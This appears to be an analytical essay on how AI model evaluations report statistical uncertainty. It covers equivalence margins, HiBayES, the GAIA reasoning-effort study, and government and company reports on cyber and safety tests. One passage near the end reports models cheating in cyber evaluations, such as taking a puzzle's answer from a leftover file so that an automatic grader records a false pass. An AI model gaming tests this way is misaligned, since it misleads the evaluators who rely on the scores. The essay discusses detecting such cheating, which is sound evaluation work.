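The rule for equivalence is more harmful because poor measurement makes a finding of equivalence more likely. If one model gets 5 of 10 items right and another gets 500 of 1,000, the first interval runs from about 23% to 77% and the second from 47% to 53%. The second lies inside the first, so HiBayES would classify the models as equivalent, although either could be 27 points better than the other. If the first model instead got 510 of 1,000 items right, the evidence that the two are close would be far stronger, but the intervals would overlap only partly and HiBayES would classify the comparison as "inconclusive".

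A sounder method is to calculate an interval for the difference itself and compare it with a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains how to do this with two one-sided tests. One test must rule out that the first model is better by more than the margin, and the other that it is worse by more than the margin. Both succeed at the 5% level if and only if the 90% interval for the difference lies between minus and plus the margin. With 510 and 500 correct answers out of 1,000, that interval runs from −2.7 to +4.7 points, so the models are equivalent within a margin of 5 points. With 5 of 10 against 500 of 1,000, it runs from about −23 to +23 points, so the result is inconclusive.

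The Bayesian version works similarly. According to *Analysis of Bayesian posterior significance and effect size indices*, a 2020 paper on medical statistics, a difference is practically zero when all its plausible values lie inside a "region of practical equivalence". HiBayES could apply this test with little extra work, since subtracting one model's draws from the other's gives the distribution of the difference. Bowyer and colleagues subtract draws in this way, and also report the share of draws in which one model is better. That share alone can't establish equivalence. If one model scores 5 out of 10 and the other 500 out of 1,000, the share is 50%, as it would be for two models measured precisely and found equal. The probability that the difference is under 5 percentage points is more useful, and in this example it is only about one in four.

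Researchers have to choose the margin themselves, since no formula supplies it. Tomek and colleagues say that it depends on the context and on the consequences of acting on the result, and Harms and Lakens (2018), in *Making 'null effects' informative*, add that researchers should fix it before they collect data. A regulator who wants to know whether a new model is no more dangerous than its predecessor would need a tighter margin than a company choosing between two chatbots. Tight margins require many items. On Miller's assumptions, with *ω*² = 1/9 and no random variation in a model's score on a given item, showing that two equally good models are within 3 points of each other takes about 1,060 items for 80% power, slightly more than detecting a 3-point gap.

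### Reasoning effort on GAIA

Luettgau and colleagues also use HiBayES to ask whether AI agents do better when they reason for longer. They tested four models on the 165 tasks of GAIA, which has three levels of difficulty, with 10 runs per task. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini ran at up to four levels of reasoning effort, from none to high. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5-preview ran only without reasoning. The tests produced 11,650 observations, about 80% of them from o1 and o3-mini.

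A binomial model fits GAIA's all-or-nothing results poorly because it treats every run of every task as a toss of the same coin. If the success rate is 50%, only 0.2% of tasks should have ten passes or ten failures in ten runs. A beta-binomial model instead draws a separate success rate for each task from a beta distribution, which can be U-shaped, with most rates near 0 or 1. One such distribution, also with an average of 50%, gives ten passes or ten failures on 35% of tasks.

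Luettgau and colleagues compared the statistical models using WAIC, which estimates how well each would predict new data. The beta-binomial model did better than the binomial one. Both included a term for the difficulty of each task, so the advantage probably comes from the beta-binomial model giving every combination of AI model, task and effort level its own success rate. This allows it to represent cases where one AI model always passes a task that another always fails.

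The beta-binomial model also beat a "null" model without reasoning effort, which the paper takes as evidence that effort matters. But the null model was binomial, so the two models differed in more than effort. A beta-binomial model without effort would have been the right comparison. The estimated effects are better evidence. More effort helped o3-mini at all three levels of difficulty and o1 on easy and medium tasks. The estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5-preview were close to zero, but neither was run with reasoning, so the data can't show how reasoning affects them.

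Luettgau and colleagues conclude that effort was "not effective" for o1 on hard tasks and that the cost of high effort may be less justified there. They base this on an interval for the effect that includes zero, which doesn't rule out a useful benefit. They also fit a single straight-line effect across all effort levels, so their analysis can't show whether going from intermediate to high effort is worth the cost. To decide that, a tester would need an interval for the gain from that step and a judgement of how large a gain would justify the cost.

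## How far testers of frontier models report uncertainty

Testers can report uncertainty without writing their own software. In April 2024 AISI released Inspect, a free framework for running evaluations that can compute a standard error for each score, a feature that Miller's paper endorsed. Inspect also supports early stopping. According to its documentation page *Early Stopping*, it can apply a rule before each run and skip the run if earlier results make it unnecessary. The tester has to supply the rule, and the example on the page simply skips half the runs at random. Inspect logs every skipped run, so other people can check what the rule did.

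The HiBayES package requires more of its users. Luettgau and colleagues designed it to work with Inspect's logs, for analysts who have already explored their data and have candidate statistical models in mind. It keeps versions of the data, code and fitted models so that others can repeat the analysis. Its website doesn't list any users outside AISI, and AISI's own 2026 posts on hacking ability, discussed below, don't mention it.

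### Official guidance

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that works with AI companies on testing, published draft guidance on automated benchmarks in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft, NIST AI 800-2, until 31 March. The guidance is for developers, companies that use AI models, and outside evaluators. It is voluntary, so it does not require developers to report uncertainty alongside a percentage score.

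*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, describes the draft's statistical advice. The draft separates the randomness in a model's answers from the choice of items, as Miller does, and warns that the analysis may not account for prompt format or the test environment. It also suggests that testers consider publishing results for individual items, which would let readers make paired comparisons. The draft treats the number of runs per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

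The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be required because they show how reliable an agent is, rather than because they narrow the intervals. If an agent always fails the same tasks, like Model A in the first section, a company can avoid using it for them, but this isn't possible with an agent like Model B, which fails different tasks each time. They tested 14 leading models with five runs per task and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy had risen steadily.

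This is a good reason to repeat items even where doing so barely narrows the interval for the overall score. But it is easier to show in five runs that an agent is unreliable than that it is reliable. If an agent passes a task all five times, the Wilson interval for its success rate on that task still extends down to 57%.

Governments are also developing shared advice through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In a July 2026 post about the network's meeting in Seoul, AISI said the members were continuing to outline best practice.

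### Results from government testers

Three 2026 publications on hacking ability show what government testers report. In April, AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which tested an Anthropic model on hacking puzzles and on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, estimates time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time, with length measured by how long a human expert would need. In July, AISI and CAISI published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

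| | AISI on Mythos Preview | AISI on time horizons | UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Unstated number of puzzles; two networks | Unstated total; six tasks of 8 hours or more | 41 hacking tasks; one network |
| Runs per item | 5 for puzzles; 10 for The Last Ones | Unstated | Unstated for tasks; 10 for the network |
| Interval | Lowest to highest run, for The Last Ones | 50% and 95% bands from resampling tasks and runs | 95% confidence intervals for the tasks |
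| Paired test | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Accuracy meant | Unstated | Generalized | Unstated |

The band from the lowest to the highest run is a poor substitute for a confidence interval. As a tester adds runs, a confidence interval for the average shrinks, but this band tends to widen because each new run can set a new extreme. If results follow a bell curve, the expected distance between the extremes is about 2.3 standard deviations with 5 runs, 3.1 with 10 and 3.5 with 15. AISI's chart includes models with 5, 10 and 15 runs, so a model can have a wider band just because AISI ran it more times.

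The ten attempts at The Last Ones are also ten runs of a single item. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed the network in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version in 6 of 10. If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance more than a third of the time. In 3 of 10 attempts, the later version also completed "Cooling Tower", a second network that the first version had failed to complete. That makes a real improvement more likely. Still, an interval from ten attempts at one network can't show how well the model would do on a different network.

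The time horizons come closest to what Miller recommends. AISI limits its claim to tasks similar to those in its suite, and its resampling varies the tasks as well as the runs. But resampling can't produce failures that nobody observed, and Mythos Preview passed all six of the longest tasks on every run. A Wilson interval for six passes out of six extends down to 61%, so these tasks alone can't show that the model's success rate on tasks of that length is above 80%. AISI acknowledges that a larger sample of long tasks could raise or lower its estimates.

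AISI also estimates how quickly the time horizon grows. In February 2026 it put the doubling time at 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This range shows that the estimate doesn't depend heavily on one model, but it isn't a confidence interval. AISI's estimate three months earlier was 8 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, have since done much better than the February trend predicted.

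### Results from companies

In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Ian Arawjo finds that many of the charts AI companies publish have no error bars, and that most of the rest show one standard error either side of the score. A bar of that width contains the true value only about 68% of the time, but readers tend to assume it almost always does. Some companies don't label their bars at all. The only 95% intervals he came across were in the time-horizon estimates of METR, a non-profit that tests leading models.

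Arawjo's evidence is a collection of examples, so it can't show what share of company reports include intervals. He also cites a finding that only 16% of 445 academic papers on benchmarks used any statistical test.

One of Arawjo's examples is a label on some of Anthropic's recent results: "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". He objects that readers can't tell from this whether the bars show a standard error or a confidence interval. If "within problems" means that Anthropic resampled only the runs of each problem, the bars reflect random variation between runs but not the choice of problems, so they describe benchmark accuracy.

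Comparisons with competitors have a further weakness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report published with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, averages the company's coding scores over five runs but takes competitors' scores from their own cards, according to Digital Applied (2026), a website that reviewed it. Published averages alone don't allow a paired comparison. The test settings may also differ, and they can affect scores more than chance does. On the benchmark FrontierCode Diamond, Anthropic's models scored about 11.5% at low reasoning effort and 30.9% at maximum effort.

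When a company compares its own models, it can report an interval for the difference between their scores. In a September 2026 report, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1's accuracy on factual questions as slightly below that of Mythos 5, but "within error bars". An interval for the difference would show how large a decline is consistent with the data.

The GPT-5.5 system card has a similar problem. OpenAI writes that the model "performs on par with" its predecessor on tests of harmful content and that most declines "are not statistically significant".

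The number of prompts determines how well the second finding supports the first. OpenAI's listed scores for extremist content range from 0.925 to 1.000. With 40 prompts, the gap would be three answers. If two equally good models disagreed on three prompts, one of them would do better on all three a quarter of the time. With 400 prompts, the gap would be 30 answers, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

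Some of the most important evidence comes from very small samples. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's trials of whether Claude Mythos 5.2 helps people with difficult biology and chemistry work. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and in the other, 14 of 16 said so. The Wilson intervals for the share of similar people who would give that answer are 57% to 93% and 64% to 97%. To measure how many would actually fail without the model, Anthropic would need a comparison group working without it.

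Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model didn't cross its next threshold for biological risk, but objects that readers can't tell what result would have crossed it. Without a stated threshold, even a precise interval wouldn't show whether the model had crossed it.

METR (2026) also tested Mythos 5.2 before release and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on one task, which was based on a contest to train a small language model quickly. A tester can't estimate from a single task how much the result would vary across tasks.

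### Reasons for small samples and missing tests

On the 41 hacking tasks, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, while the most capable models did so on 20 tasks on average. UK AISI and CAISI describe Kimi K3 as "significantly below" those models without naming a test, but the difference is so large that the data clearly support the description without one.

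Their claim that Kimi K3 outperforms GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, is less well supported. Kimi K3 scored 32% on these tasks and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. If every task were scored pass or fail, the unpaired 95% interval for the difference would run from about −11 to +27 percentage points. Partial credit and pairing would probably both narrow it. Kimi K3 also did better on the network attack, where it reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, but the report doesn't give the spread of those results.

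Cost limits the number of attempts. An attempt at The Last Ones can use up to 100 million tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. For three older models, AISI made 15 attempts with a limit of 10 million tokens but only 5 with the full 100 million.

Time and access can also limit a test. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment a week later. They ran only some of their usual tests because of how the model was hosted. They state that their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability has a wider interval as a result, because it comes from a single benchmark. This is a good way to handle a rushed test because it shows readers how the missing data affected the estimate's precision.

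Testers also keep some test items private. Publishing a hacking task can spoil it for later tests, since developers may train new models on it. That is a good reason to withhold the task, but a weaker reason to withhold the number of tasks and runs. Testers could also publish each model's passes and failures under anonymous task labels, which would be enough for a paired comparison.

### Errors that more runs do not remove

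Like grader bias, the conditions of a test can push every score in the same direction, and more runs don't correct this.

Limits on computing are one such condition. When AISI estimates time horizons, it allows each model 2.5 million tokens per task. GPT-5.5 passed five of the six longest tasks on every run with this cap, and also solved the sixth on every attempt without it. AISI keeps the cap to compare models over time, and because success rates without it are too high to calculate a time horizon.

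Fixing the token cap is sensible for tracking a trend, but it makes the results a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do with a larger budget. AISI reports that recent models benefit more than older ones from extra tokens, so a fixed cap probably also understates progress. In a summer 2026 post on computing budgets, AISI confirmed that raising the caps changes how fast the most capable models appear to improve.

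The human completion times are another source of error. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. If those estimates are consistently too high, every model's time horizon is too long, and resampling the tasks won't reveal the error.

Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. In July 2026, AISI reported that it found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. For example, if a model finds the answer to a hacking puzzle in a file that the tester left behind by mistake, an automatic grader may record a pass even though the model never broke into the target system. If the model does this on every run, repeating the test makes the false result look more reliable.

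Testers can detect this only by reading the transcripts of what the model did or by searching them with software. AISI has released tools for this, and the Princeton researchers want NIST to treat publishing transcripts as essential for judging whether agents are safe.

Outside testers can end up measuring the wrong model. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations could not fully test Claude Fable 5 because its safeguards blocked some prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On the benchmark ProgramBench, this fallback happened 100% of the time. A tester who didn't notice could have calculated a correct uncertainty interval for Opus 4.8's score and reported it as Fable 5's.

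The test items can be faulty too. OpenAI investigated a low score of 0.868 in its tests for hateful content and traced it to requests to translate offensive text. Its policies allow such translations, so the score was misleading, and running the same items more times would not have corrected it.

Some of these errors, such as tight budgets and fallbacks to a weaker model, lower the score, while undetected cheating raises it, and there's no reason to expect them to cancel out. Testers can estimate some of them by changing one condition at a time, such as by rerunning a sample of failed tasks with a larger budget, or by checking a sample of passes for cheating and recalculating the score without the false passes. AISI took the first approach when it removed the token cap for GPT-5.5, and a single task was enough to show that the cap had hidden an ability.
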